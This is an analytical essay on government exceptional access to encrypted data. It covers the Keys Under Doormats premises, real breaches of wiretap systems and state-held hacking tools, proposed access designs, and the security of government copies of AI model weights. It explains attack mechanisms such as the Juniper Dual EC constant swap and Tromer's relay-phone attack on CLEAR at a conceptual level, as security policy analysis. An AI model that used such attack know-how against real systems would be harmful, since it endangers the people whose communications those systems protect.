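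Under premise 3, attackers can also get in through a mistake in the access system. Premises 4 and 5 concern the size of the loss. An escrow agent can replace a stolen key for future messages, but the thief keeps the old key and any recorded messages it decrypts. Replacing keys built into phones that people already own is expensive and often infeasible. Under premise 6, the other risks multiply because each government that gets access adds more keyholders.

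If the first five premises hold, a system with exceptional access is less secure than the same system without it. The premises don't settle whether access is worth the loss of security, because that also depends on how much crime it would help to solve. The 1997 report left that question open. The 2015 report called the proposals "unworkable in practice", which is a stronger conclusion than the premises support. The computer scientist Joan Feigenbaum wrote in 2019, in a passage that Monteiro quotes, that nobody had shown that every useful form of access carries unacceptable risk.

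### Was the target too vague, and is some risk worth bearing?

Two replies to *Keys Under Doormats* appeared on 12 July 2015, within a week of its publication. One was a *Washington Post* column by Stewart Baker, who had argued the government's side in the 1990s. Baker (2015), reposted in *Ad hoc "exceptional access" discussion at Crypto'15*, mocked the cryptographers for insisting that the government produce concrete technical requirements before it regulated. He compared them to electricity companies that refuse to stop burning coal until the government designs an equally cheap, cleaner power plant. He also noted that every thousand lines of new code make a security flaw more likely, yet nobody asks companies to stop writing software. Companies manage that risk with reviews and testing, and he thought they could manage the risk of government access the same way.

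The other reply, *Thoughts on Encryption and Going Dark, Part II* (Wittes, 2015), came from Benjamin Wittes, editor of the national security website *Lawfare*. He agreed with Comey's aim and suspected that the security risk was smaller than the report suggested, because companies and governments already protect other very valuable targets. He thought the question was whether access would add more security than it took away. He quoted Herb Lin, a cybersecurity expert who had told the Senate that neither side could prove its case without new research.

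They disagreed about who should do that research. The report treated it as the government's job. Comey wanted the law to state the required result and let each company choose a method. Wittes saw that companies might then compete to find the safest design. He also saw that if no safe design existed, the law would in effect require them to build insecure products. He advised against a mandate for now.

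The complaint about vagueness applies mainly to the 2015 report, because the 1997 group could work from published regulations. Neumann and his co-authors admitted that they were guessing at what the police wanted. They offered their reading as a starting point and listed questions that a proposal should answer, such as which systems it would cover, whether outsiders could review the design, and who would be liable if the keys leaked. When somebody put forward a proposal in 2016, the group published a list of common weaknesses in such schemes, which Schneier (2016) summarises in *More on the Going Dark Debate*. They include dependence on a few powerful keys (premise 4), repeated use of those keys (premise 2), and the assumption that national borders do not matter (premise 6).

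Landau responded to the argument that some risk is worth bearing. She wrote that the internet is already insecure and that encryption is one of the tools people use to protect themselves on it, so an access requirement would weaken that protection. She preferred that investigators hack individual suspects' devices using existing flaws. This costs more per suspect, but she considered the expense justified because it leaves everyone else's encryption intact.

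Baker's comparison with ordinary software is a fair answer to premise 3, but it does not address premises 1 and 4. A new feature might contain a flaw that lets an attacker in, whereas an escrowed key can decrypt people's data from the day somebody creates it. Wittes's point about valuable targets is harder to dismiss, since phone makers already guard the keys that certify their software updates as genuine. Green, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, later replied that a company might use an update key once a month, while police requests would require an unlocking key many times a day and more employees would need access to it. His reply depends on premise 2 and is much weaker if requests are rare.

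## What do breaches of wiretap systems and of state-held secrets show?

In 2015 both sides were largely arguing about what might happen. Actual breaches provide some evidence, and they fall into two groups. In some, outsiders took over access a company had built for a government, such as the wiretap function in a telephone exchange. In others, they stole something a government kept on its own computers, such as a hacking tool. The two groups support different conclusions, though commentators often list them together.

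### The wiretaps on the Greek government

In 2004 somebody used Vodafone Greece's own exchanges to tap the prime minister's phone. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructed the case from parliamentary testimony and technical records. The Swedish manufacturer Ericsson supplied the exchanges, and its software could copy a customer's calls to a second line for the police. Ericsson sold a separate program for managing these taps, which kept its own list of requests that an auditor could compare with the taps actually running. Vodafone had not bought that program, but a routine upgrade in early 2003 had installed the tapping software anyway.

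In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed about 6,500 lines of code on three telephone exchanges. The code turned on the exchanges' tapping software directly and sent a copy of each call to "shadow" mobile phones. It also hid itself from the commands that technicians used to list running programs. The intruders tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, several activists and an employee of the US embassy.

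The taps ran for about seven months. They were discovered after the intruders updated their code in January 2005 and accidentally blocked some text messages. Ericsson investigated and found the code in March. Vodafone removed it within days, which almost certainly warned the intruders. It later lost access logs and visitor records that might have identified them. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million.

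In his blog post *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis notes that Matt Blaze saw the case as evidence that wiretap functions attract abuse. Steven Bellovin, who co-wrote the 1997 and 2015 reports, agreed and stressed the need for good logs. The case supports both points. Ericsson's tapping software saved the intruders the work of writing their own, and Vodafone had no list of authorised taps to check against. However, the intruders needed deep control of the exchanges before they could use Ericsson's software, and people with that much control and skill might have written their own.

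### Juniper's changed lock

Juniper Networks, a US company, made firewalls that businesses and the US government used for virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted links across the internet. In 2008 Juniper began using Dual EC, the NSA-designed method that later came under suspicion, to generate the random numbers for these links. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reverse-engineered dozens of versions of the firewall software to work out what happened next (*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, 2018).

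Dual EC uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Whoever chooses the points can arrange to know a secret number, d, that connects them. Nobody else has a practical way to find d. The numbers from Ann and Ben's key exchange show why d matters. Let the two public values be 5 and 8, and let d be 6, because 5^6 mod 23 = 8. If the generator's hidden state is 15, it produces an output and then a new hidden state:

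Output: 5^15 mod 23 = 19

New state: 8^15 mod 23 = 2

Someone who sees the output and knows d can calculate the new state without learning the old one:

19^6 mod 23 = 2

From then on, they can predict every "random" number the generator produces, including the secret numbers behind the encryption keys.

For this attack, an attacker needs to see most of an output, about 26 bytes. Juniper's firewalls send a random number unencrypted at the start of each VPN connection, and in the 2008 release that introduced Dual EC, Juniper lengthened this number from 20 bytes to 32. Juniper also intended to scramble the output with a second generator, but a programming error kept that generator from ever running.

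Juniper used its own Q rather than the standard one, and has never explained how it chose the point. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone had the matching d. By September 2012 someone had broken into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with another point, presumably one whose d they knew. Juniper distributed the altered software for more than three years before an internal review found the change in December 2015. No one has published a count of the connections the intruders decrypted. Checkoway and colleagues showed that the attack was practical by installing their own Q on a real firewall and decrypting all three test connections.

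The NSA uses the term "nobody but us", or NOBUS, for access that is supposed to work only for its owner. Clipper was meant to have this property because only the escrow agents held the keys. The intruders at Juniper changed the code so that a key of their own would work, so they did not need to steal one. Splitting an escrowed key between two agencies would not prevent this kind of attack.

Intruders who can edit a company's source code can do damage whether or not it contains an access feature. By April 2013 somebody had also added a master password to Juniper's software, and that password did not rely on Dual EC. However, Checkoway and colleagues argue that adding a backdoor from scratch to decrypt traffic would usually take extensive changes that reviewers might notice. Replacing Q changed only a few constants, and no test of the generator's output could have revealed it.

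### What Salt Typhoon reached

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese state. It broke into telephone and internet companies, including US carriers that the 1994 law requires to build wiretapping into their networks. The FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) confirmed in a joint statement that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people (mostly in government or politics), and copied information that was subject to court-ordered surveillance requests.

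The intrusions were very large:

- The hackers had entered about 80 companies worldwide by December 2024 and accessed the communications of some 150 high-value targets, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024).
- At least nine of the companies were major US providers, including Verizon and AT&T, as Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports.
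- An FBI official said in February 2026 that the group had stolen information from "well over a million Americans". Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026) adds that the intrusions began by 2019, about five years before the FBI started investigating, and that nobody had confirmed that the hackers were gone.

Officials have not confirmed that the hackers came in through a government backdoor, though many people cite the case as proof that they did. A senior FBI official told reporters in December 2024 that the hackers had accessed wiretap systems but had not necessarily first got in through them. At two of the companies, investigators found that the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap system. Nextgov/FCW later wrote that the group used wiretap systems to target politicians' communications,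 but the 2024 statement from the FBI and CISA lists the two losses separately without connecting them.

The carriers would have been vulnerable even without a wiretap function. A study that CISA commissioned in 2022 and kept from the public for four years had already found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telephone networks. The wiretap systems added a different kind of loss because they contained information about whom the United States was watching. A foreign intelligence service could use that information to work out which of its agents were under suspicion.

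The breach also changed the government's advice. In December 2024 Jeff Greene, a senior CISA official, told Americans that "encryption is your friend" and advised them to avoid sending unencrypted messages. Reuters' *US official fighting Chinese telecom intrusions urges more encryption* (2024) called this a stark break with earlier government messaging, and quoted FBI director Christopher Wray's earlier description of strong encryption as "an urgent public safety issue". End-to-end encryption would have protected the content of calls and messages on the breached networks, but not the records of who contacted whom.

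Greene's advice is good evidence that encryption protects people when hackers breach a carrier's network. It is weaker evidence against escrow, since the hackers also couldn't have read messages encrypted with an escrowed key unless they had breached the escrow agent too.

The US response has since relied less on mandatory rules. The Federal Communications Commission adopted security rules for carriers after the breach and then rolled them back. *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would instead create best practices and independent certification.

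### The NSA's stolen tools

The NSA looks for flaws in widely used software and keeps some of them secret to use them for spying. This relies on a looser version of the "nobody but us" assumption, because no key restricts who can use such a flaw. The agency has to bet that nobody else will discover the flaw or steal the tool that exploits it.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's tools. One of them, EternalBlue, could take over Windows computers through a flaw in their file sharing. The *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had used it for more than five years. The agency eventually warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later.

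The public still does not know how the group got the tools. The newest files in its first release dated from 2013, so the theft may have gone unnoticed for up to three years. Investigators looking for the source found that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had taken home about 50 terabytes of material over two decades. He went to prison for that, but prosecutors never accused him of giving anything to the Shadow Brokers.

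Other governments soon used EternalBlue. On 12 May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands a ransom, used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack affected at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, and that the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The government later put the cost to the NHS at £92 million.

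NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military hackers planted it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread to companies around the world. The shipping company Maersk lost $250 million to $300 million and the drug company Merck about $870 million. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. The NSA's tools do not account for all of this damage, because NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords, which let it infect computers that already had Microsoft's fix.

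Using a secret tool can also expose it to others. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools since at least March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them from traces of an NSA attack.

### The CIA's insider

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began releasing thousands of pages about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The source was Joshua Schulte, a software engineer who had helped write the tools and had copied the files in April 2016. The CIA did not notice for almost a year, until WikiLeaks announced the release. In 2024 a court sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for the theft and for possessing child sexual abuse images. Prosecutors said the leak had cost the agency hundreds of millions of dollars.

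The CIA's October 2017 internal review estimated that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It could not give a more precise figure because the agency did not monitor what engineers did on the network where they developed the tools. Engineers shared administrator passwords, nothing effectively prevented them from copying files to removable drives, and old data stayed available to them indefinitely. The reviewers concluded that if a foreign state had taken the data and not published it, the agency might still not have known about the theft.

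The CIA kept the finished versions of its tools in a separate, better-protected folder, and the reviewers thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have it. This suggests that ordinary precautions can help even against an insider, although a single case is weak evidence.

### Personnel files and surveillance records

The US Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, held the forms that people fill in to get a security clearance, which cover debts, mental health, foreign contacts and relatives. In May 2014, hackers whom US officials linked to China entered the agency's network with a contractor's login details, and the agency did not discover them until April 2015. The hackers took background investigation records on 21.5 million people, personnel files on 4.2 million and the fingerprints of 5.6 million, with some overlap between these groups.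 The victims cannot change their fingerprints, and a foreign intelligence service can use such files for decades without revealing it, which makes the direct harm hard to measure.

A more recent breach involved surveillance data that the FBI stored itself. On 17 February 2026 the bureau began investigating unusual activity on an unclassified system that held records of whom its targets had been contacting. The intruders got in through a third party and exposed targets' phone numbers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). The system did not store the content of calls, but a foreign intelligence service could use the numbers to work out which of its people the FBI was watching. The Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident". Other news organisations reported a suspected link to China, but Nextgov/FCW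 could not confirm it.

### Why a list of breaches gives no rate

Nobody outside government knows how many secrets governments hold or for how long, so outsiders can't estimate how often those secrets are lost. Six stolen assets would be alarming out of ten, but not out of ten thousand. Secrets that stay safe don't make the news, and lists like this one rarely include the Clipper keys, which have no known leak.

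The list also leaves out thefts that nobody noticed or announced. The NSA and CIA thefts became public because somebody published the files, but an intelligence service that stole files would normally keep quiet, and victims often do too. CPO Magazine, a trade publication, notes that breaches at the FBI do not usually become public unless the intruders reach sensitive information. The true number of thefts is therefore probably higher than the known number, but the share of secrets that get stolen is still unknown.

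Thefts went unnoticed for between seven months, at Vodafone, and about five years, for Salt Typhoon, and these are only the cases that somebody discovered. A government that has seen no sign of a theft for a year or two therefore cannot be confident that none has happened.

The cases also don't show that governments guard secrets worse than companies do. Vodafone, Juniper and the carriers that Salt Typhoon entered are all private companies, and the intruders at the personnel office used a contractor's login. AI developers have had security incidents too.

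### A suspicion that proved wrong

Experts can also suspect a backdoor where there is none. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves that are now widely used for digital signatures. The NSA had supplied a starting number, or seed, for each curve without explaining where it came from. Critics worried that the agency had tried seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

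In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic used its model Claude to find out where the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the seeds were "just timestamps". The NSA had initialized an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock and used its output. Valsorda reproduced the seeds with his own program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The seed for the most familiar curve, P-256, dates from 16 August 1997.

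This makes a deliberate weakness very unlikely, because the method left the NSA little to choose from. Two cryptographers had described how an agency might aim for a hypothetical class of weak curves if it could choose among 2^70 seeds. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Valsorda generously assumed that the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable seeds that followed:

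63 million × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2^30

That is about a trillion times fewer seeds than the proposed method needed. Valsorda could not explain why about half of the seeds that seem valid never became published curves, but his estimate allows for it.

The finding does not clear Dual EC, whose constants are separate from these seeds. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) treats the NSA's backdoor in Dual EC as a fact, while Checkoway and colleagues write more cautiously that the Snowden documents strongly implied one. Juniper's version of Dual EC ran on P-256, which was a sound curve, and the danger came from the choice of the point Q.

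### Which cases are closer to a copy of model weights?

The thefts from the NSA and CIA are more closely comparable to the theft of model weights. In both cases an agency kept valuable files on its own systems, somebody copied them, and whoever obtained the tools could use them without stealing anything else, as with a copy of model weights. The personnel office breach is slightly less comparable, because the stolen files were valuable for what they revealed about people rather than as tools.

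The breaches at Vodafone, Juniper and the carriers are weaker evidence about government copies of model weights. The access features in those cases were part of systems that the public relied on, so intruders who took them over could intercept other people's communications. A government copy adds nothing to the software that the public uses, so it gives an intruder no wiretap function to turn on and no encryption backdoor to alter. These cases still show that poor logging can hide an intruder for years, which could happen on any network.

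A model's size would not necessarily prevent its theft. A trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, which is within the CIA's estimate of what Schulte took and a small fraction of what Martin carried home. The CIA's development network, which many engineers used every day, resembles the setting of a running copy. Its better-protected folder is more like the place where a dormant copy would be stored.

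Stolen model weights differ from EternalBlue in two ways. First, Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue before WannaCry struck, so organisations could protect themselves by installing an update, but no update can disable a stolen model. Second, attackers could use EternalBlue from an ordinary computer, while running a leading AI model takes expensive machines and skilled staff. The damage from stolen weights might therefore last longer, but fewer thieves would be able to cause it.

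## Have later designs for access to encrypted data met the objections?

Seven months after *Keys Under Doormats* appeared, the dispute over exceptional access reached the courts. The FBI had an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The local government agency that owned the phone allowed a search, but the FBI did not have the passcode, and too many wrong guesses could erase the data. On 16 February 2016 a federal court ordered Apple to provide "reasonable technical assistance", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption and Evolving Technology*.

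The FBI wanted Apple to build a version of the iPhone's operating system without the erase feature. The bureau could not write one itself because an iPhone accepts only system software that Apple has signed with a secret key. With that version installed, the FBI could have tried one passcode after another, and a four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possible values.

Apple refused. According to Monteiro, it argued mainly that the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders in support of their work, did not authorise such an order, and that forcing the company to write and sign code would violate its freedom of speech. The National Academies report that a magistrate judge in California sided with the government, while one in Brooklyn ruled for Apple in a similar case because Congress had considered such a power and not granted it. The FBI then got into the San Bernardino phone with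 a third party's help, so the case ended without a ruling from a higher court.

An order like this requires no escrowed key, since the company writes new software when a court demands it. A group of former officials, computer scientists and civil rights advocates later considered the method in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019). They worried that people who suspected updates of carrying government software would stop installing them, leaving known flaws unfixed. Supporters of the method replied that nobody had evidence of this. The group decided to concentrate on escrow, for which computer scientists had begun to publish new designs.

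### Ozzie's CLEAR and the relay phone

The design that got the most attention came from Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft. He called it CLEAR, and a *Wired* article made it famous in April 2018. It applies to locked phones and cannot decrypt messages in transit. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework*, describe how it would work:

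1. The phone encrypts its own storage key with the manufacturer's public key and keeps the result, the "wrapped" key, outside the encrypted storage.
2. Police who have seized the phone make it display the wrapped key as a QR code.
3. They send the code to the manufacturer with a court order.
4. The manufacturer decrypts it with a private key, which it keeps in a specially protected device, and sends back the phone's storage key.
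5. The phone unlocks and permanently blocks any further changes to its memory. The police can read the contents, but nobody can use the phone again.

CLEAR avoids a central database of users' keys because each phone carries its own. Someone who stole the manufacturer's private key would still need physical access to a phone to read its data, so they could not unlock millions of phones remotely. Destroying the phone also makes secret searches harder, because the owner would notice.

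Ozzie showed the design to a small group that included experienced cryptographers, and none of them saw a serious flaw in it. At a later meeting at Columbia University, the cryptographer Eran Tromer found one. Tromer (2018), in *Eran Tromer's Attack on Ray Ozzie's CLEAR Protocol*, explains how a criminal who has stolen a phone could trick the police into obtaining its unlocking code. The criminal programs a second phone to display the stolen phone's QR code and leaves that phone where the police will want to search it, such as at a staged crime scene. The police get a warrant, obtain the unlocking code from the manufacturer and enter it into the planted phone, which transmits it to the criminal.

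The attack must be repeated for each victim, so it cannot open phones in bulk. Tromer thought that better authentication, combined with tamper-resistant hardware or precise timing of the phone's replies, might prevent the attack but would add cost and fragility. Ozzie's 2020 patent, *Providing low risk exceptional access with verification of device possession*, adds a check that the police are holding the right phone.

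Tromer's broader criticism is harder to fix. Under CLEAR, police have to switch on the suspect's phone and trust what it displays. Forensic investigators avoid switching on a suspect's computer because it may contain hostile software. Instead, they copy its storage and examine the copy on a machine they trust. CLEAR also depends on owners being unable to modify their phones' software, and people regularly find ways to do that soon after each new release.

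Steven Bellovin, who attended the Columbia meeting, disputed Ozzie's view that the proposal had moved the debate forward. He wrote in *Ray Ozzie's Proposal* (2018) that one could draw the opposite conclusion from Tromer's discovery. He has a point, since reviewers had missed a flaw that takes one paragraph to explain. But review is meant to catch flaws, and Tromer caught this one before anybody had built the system.

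### Savage's waiting period

Stefan Savage, a computer scientist, proposed a related design in *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018). The phone would store a copy of the user's passcode in a component that its software can write to but not read. To retrieve the passcode, police would need physical possession of the phone for an extended period and an authorisation from the manufacturer that works only for that phone. Monteiro adds that the phone would notify its owner of the unlocking when it next started up.

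The waiting period is meant to stop secret and large-scale searches. A border guard who takes a phone for ten minutes cannot use the feature, and an agency that wanted to search a million people's phones would have to keep a million phones. The delay does little against an ordinary thief, who can keep a stolen phone until the wait is over. To stop thieves, the design relies on the manufacturer to protect its authorisation key and recognise false requests. Savage suggested defences against Tromer's attack but did not build them into a complete protocol, and presented the design as a starting point for research.

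*Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, 2019) proposes a way to unlock phones without the manufacturer. Each phone would secretly pick other people's phones at random to act as its jury. To unlock a suspect's phone, police would need approval from a group of courts, charities and universities to learn which phones were on the jury. They would then have to find enough of those phones in person. A foreign spy would struggle to do this, and a government could not do it thousands of times without the public noticing. The design fails if the police can secretly coerce all the approving bodies, and it needs secure hardware in every phone.

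### Is an unlocking key as safe as an update key?

Ozzie's and Savage's designs both rely on the manufacturer to guard a very powerful key. Savage argued that manufacturers already guard such keys. Anyone who stole the key that signs Apple's updates could make hostile software look genuine, yet people accept that risk. By this reasoning, a company that can protect an update key should be able to protect an unlocking key in the same way.

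Matthew Green replied that the company would use an unlocking key far more often. Monteiro credits Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher on encryption policy, with the point that handling so many requests would give more people access to the key. The FBI's figures give some idea of how many requests there might be. In 2017 the bureau said it had been unable to open about 7,500 devices over roughly a year, and it later reduced the figure to between 1,000 and 2,000. Over 250 working days, the first figure comes to 30 devices a day and the second to between four and eight. The devices came from several manufacturers, so each would receive fewer requests, but the figures exclude thousands of state and local police forces and every other country.

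Unlocking keys and update keys differ in more than how often a company uses them. The National Academies observed that a thief with an unlocking key can read the contents of a phone immediately, but a thief with an update key still has to write hostile software and get it onto the phone. Misuse of an update key is also easier to detect, because the hostile software carries a signature that researchers may find, whereas decrypting data with a stolen unlocking key leaves no such evidence. *Ray Ozzie's Encryption Backdoor* (Schneier, 2018) quotes Green making this point about escrow in general. He wrote that there is "no detection system for key theft", and no system for replacing the keys afterwards.

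Savage suggested requiring several employees to cooperate before anyone could use the key, and publishing records of its use. Mayank Varia, another designer of access systems, suggested that a manufacturer could handle unlocking requests on the same schedule as its updates, taking the key out perhaps once a month to process all the waiting requests together. This largely answers Green's objection about frequency. Monthly processing would be too slow to help in a kidnapping, but many investigations could tolerate the delay. More than two months after the San Bernardino attack, for example, the FBI was still waiting to get into the phone. Monthly processing would not, however, make a stolen key easier to detect.

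### Making decryption expensive

Charles Wright and Varia proposed a design in 2018 that has no escrowed key to steal. They called it a "crypto crumple zone", after the part of a car built to collapse in a crash. The sender's software creates each message's key so that anyone can recover it by solving a mathematical puzzle, but each solution takes so much computing that it is expensive.

Before decrypting any messages, an agency has to solve a "gatekeeper" puzzle, which Wright and Varia wanted to cost between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. It then has to spend between $1,000 and $1 million on each message, by their estimate. They based part of the puzzle on the calculation that Bitcoin miners perform, because the market for mining shows what that calculation costs in practice.

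The charge for each message is meant to make mass surveillance unaffordable:

| Messages decrypted | At $1,000 each | At $1 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,000 | $100 million |
| 1 million | $1 billion | $1 trillion |

Unlike Clipper, which split each key between two agencies, this scheme has no keyholder to bribe, hack or impersonate. But anybody with enough money can use it. Varia (2018) acknowledges in *A Roadmap for Exceptional Access Research* that the scheme separates states from everyone else but not from one another, so Chinese intelligence could pay to read American messages. The scheme also does not check for a warrant or leave a public record, although a designer could combine it with a system that did both.

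Setting the right price is difficult. Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, call the idea theoretically elegant but doubt that police would accept prohibitive costs in legitimate investigations. The price also falls as computing gets cheaper. Varia told Route Fifty, in *Crypto crumpling could solve the encryption conundrum* (2018), that the gatekeeper puzzle would change every year or two and was meant to stay too hard for anyone but states for a few years after that. But a new puzzle protects only new messages. If computing costs halved every two years, a message recorded today that would cost a spy $1,000 to decrypt now would cost about $31 in ten years.

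### Decryption that leaves a public record

Green had objected to CLEAR because nobody can tell when a thief is using an escrowed key. He and his co-authors set out to solve this problem with ARLEAS, their 2021 design. It makes decryption impossible until the police have published some information about it on a ledger, a public record that people can add to but not delete from.

The simpler version covers only messages that people send after a warrant takes effect. A judge approves the warrant, and the police post it to the ledger in encrypted form, with whatever details the rules require them to disclose. Every user's software fetches the latest post and encrypts each message twice. The recipient can decrypt the first copy as usual. What the police get from the second depends on a test, θ, of whether the warrant w covers the message m:

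If θ(w, m) = 1, the police recover m.

If θ(w, m) = 0, they learn nothing about m.

The sender's phone can apply the warrant without learning whom it names. The system can also enforce public limits, such as a maximum number of targets, by rejecting any warrant that exceeds them. A corrupt judge and a corrupt police force could still work together to spy on people, but they would have to leave a public entry each time. If auditors found entries that matched no real case, the operators could replace the keys.

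Police often want older messages, though, because they usually learn who the suspects are after the crime. No warrant exists yet when the sender encrypts such a message, so the obvious solution is a master key that opens everything. To avoid one, Green and colleagues used extractable witness encryption, in which the sender encrypts a message to a statement instead of a key. Here the statement would be that a judge has approved a warrant covering the message and that the ledger records the warrant. Anyone who can prove the statement can decrypt the message.

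Cryptographers have built encryption of this kind only for some narrow types of statement, and they doubt that a version for every type can exist. Green and colleagues also proved that any system that gives access to old messages and meets their definition of abuse resistance would itself provide a form of this encryption, so a cleverer protocol cannot avoid the problem. They concluded that access to old messages may be "innately susceptible to abuse". Their result comes closer than any other on exceptional access to a proof of impossibility. It does not rule out a solution for the particular statements that such a system would need, and it does not apply to systems that cover only future messages.

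Green and colleagues did not intend anyone to deploy ARLEAS. They also pointed out that a careful criminal could encrypt a message with separate software before sending it, so the police would decrypt the outer layer and find a second layer of encryption inside.

### A silent participant in the chat

In late 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested a method that needs no new cryptography. Messaging companies already manage who belongs to each group chat and distribute the participants' public keys. Under a warrant, the company would add the police to a suspect's chat without telling the other members. The members' phones would then encrypt each new message for the police as well as for the rest of the group. Critics called this the "ghost" proposal.

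The method avoids two of the problems the cryptographers described in 2015. No escrow agent stores keys, and the phones can still delete each session key after use, so the police cannot read anything from before they joined. But the company has to alter its software to hide the extra participant, so users can no longer rely on the app to show who is in the conversation. An intruder who controlled the company's systems could also add participants. The people who tapped the Greek prime minister's phone used a similar method, making Vodafone's exchanges copy calls to their "shadow" phones.

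Levy and Robinson published the idea with a set of principles for judging access schemes. One principle was that a scheme should not fundamentally change the trust between a company and its users. Landau called this principle "quite important" in an essay for *Lawfare*. A feature that works by misleading users about who can read their messages is hard to reconcile with it.

A government can keep individual targets secret while revealing the scale of its surveillance. Kleppmann (2021), in *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors*, proposed a messaging design in which each interception needs an entry in a public log and each entry can target only one device. Outsiders could then count the devices under surveillance, and a board with legal powers would check every entry against a warrant. Like ARLEAS, this design helps people discover abuse but does not prevent it.

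### What the expert reviews concluded

The National Academies' 2018 study set out options ranging from no new law to a law requiring a particular technology, but did not choose between these designs. It also listed questions for policymakers to ask about any proposal, such as how well it would work, how it would affect security and who would pay. Bellovin and colleagues asked those questions about CLEAR and found that most could not be answered. They called CLEAR "a sketch of an idea" and advised against basing a law on it.

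The Carnegie group distinguished more sharply between the harder and easier cases. Its members included a former general counsel of the FBI, a former deputy director of the NSA, and Landau and Rivest, who had signed the 2015 report. They agreed that the most promising subject for discussion was data stored on phones, with the escrowed key kept on the phone and no way to reach it remotely. An attacker would then have to steal phones one at a time. For messages in transit, they found no approach that seemed reasonably promising and said governments should not pursue access for now. Storing or linking session keys would end forward secrecy and create "a massive target" for criminals and foreign spies.

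The Carnegie group did not endorse any existing design for phones either. Varia, who had helped invent one of the designs, wrote in 2018 that none had been vetted enough and that deploying any of them would put the whole digital ecosystem at risk. In a February 2026 review, Monteiro found that researchers with differing views of exceptional access agreed that no proposal was ready for billions of phones. Most of the statements behind that finding date from 2018 to 2021, and the review describes no major new design for police access since ARLEAS.

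That is strong evidence against requiring companies to adopt any of these designs today. It does not prove that no safe design can exist, and the only proof of that kind concerns old messages. Many cryptographers do not want to work on the problem, which may partly explain the lack of progress. Some argue that such research takes time away from improving security and lets politicians claim that experts are divided. Their concern had some basis, since the US attorney general cited Ozzie's proposal in a 2019 speech in support of access.

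Better cryptography would not settle which countries get access. Varia considers this problem "irremediable", although he favours more research. Bellovin and colleagues expected that if the United States required CLEAR, most other developed countries would demand the same, and many would want unlocking centres on their own territory. Each centre would need a copy of the manufacturer's key or a quick way to get answers from someone who had one.

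Governments have sought access to encrypted data without waiting for a better design. In 2025 news organisations reported that Britain had agreed to drop its order for access to Apple's encrypted iCloud storage after senior US officials intervened. They later reported that Britain had issued a second order covering only British citizens' data. The European Union considered requiring messaging companies to scan users' devices for images of child abuse before the images were encrypted, but by early 2026 it had removed that requirement from its draft law.

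## Which governments hold or want copies of model weights?

The best-documented government copy of a leading commercial model is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons for the US Department of Energy. In 2025 the lab installed an OpenAI model on one of its supercomputers. A Senate bill would let the department request weights from any developer of a sufficiently large model. A 2026 executive order also offers federal agencies early access to new models, on terms the government has kept secret.

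### The briefcases at Los Alamos

OpenAI announced the plan on 30 January 2025 in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. The company would work with Microsoft to put one of its "o-series" models, which reason through a problem before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists from two other nuclear weapons labs, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the supercomputer. Los Alamos added that Venado would move to a classified network.

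In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at the lab with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then one of the company's newest models. The primary account of the delivery is Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which the journalist Joshua Keating published in April 2026 after visiting the lab.

That report is the only source for the briefcases, but the installation is also supported by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which announced on 28 August 2025 that Venado was running o3 on a classified network. The lab said only that the move to that network happened "earlier this year", while Vox dates it to August.

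Researchers at all three labs make heavy use of this running copy from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. The lab said the model's uses include research on the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats. Vox reports that it is also used for weapons research, and one official suggested that AI could help to find less reactive explosives and cheaper components. Gary Grider, who runs the lab's high-performance computing, told Vox that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

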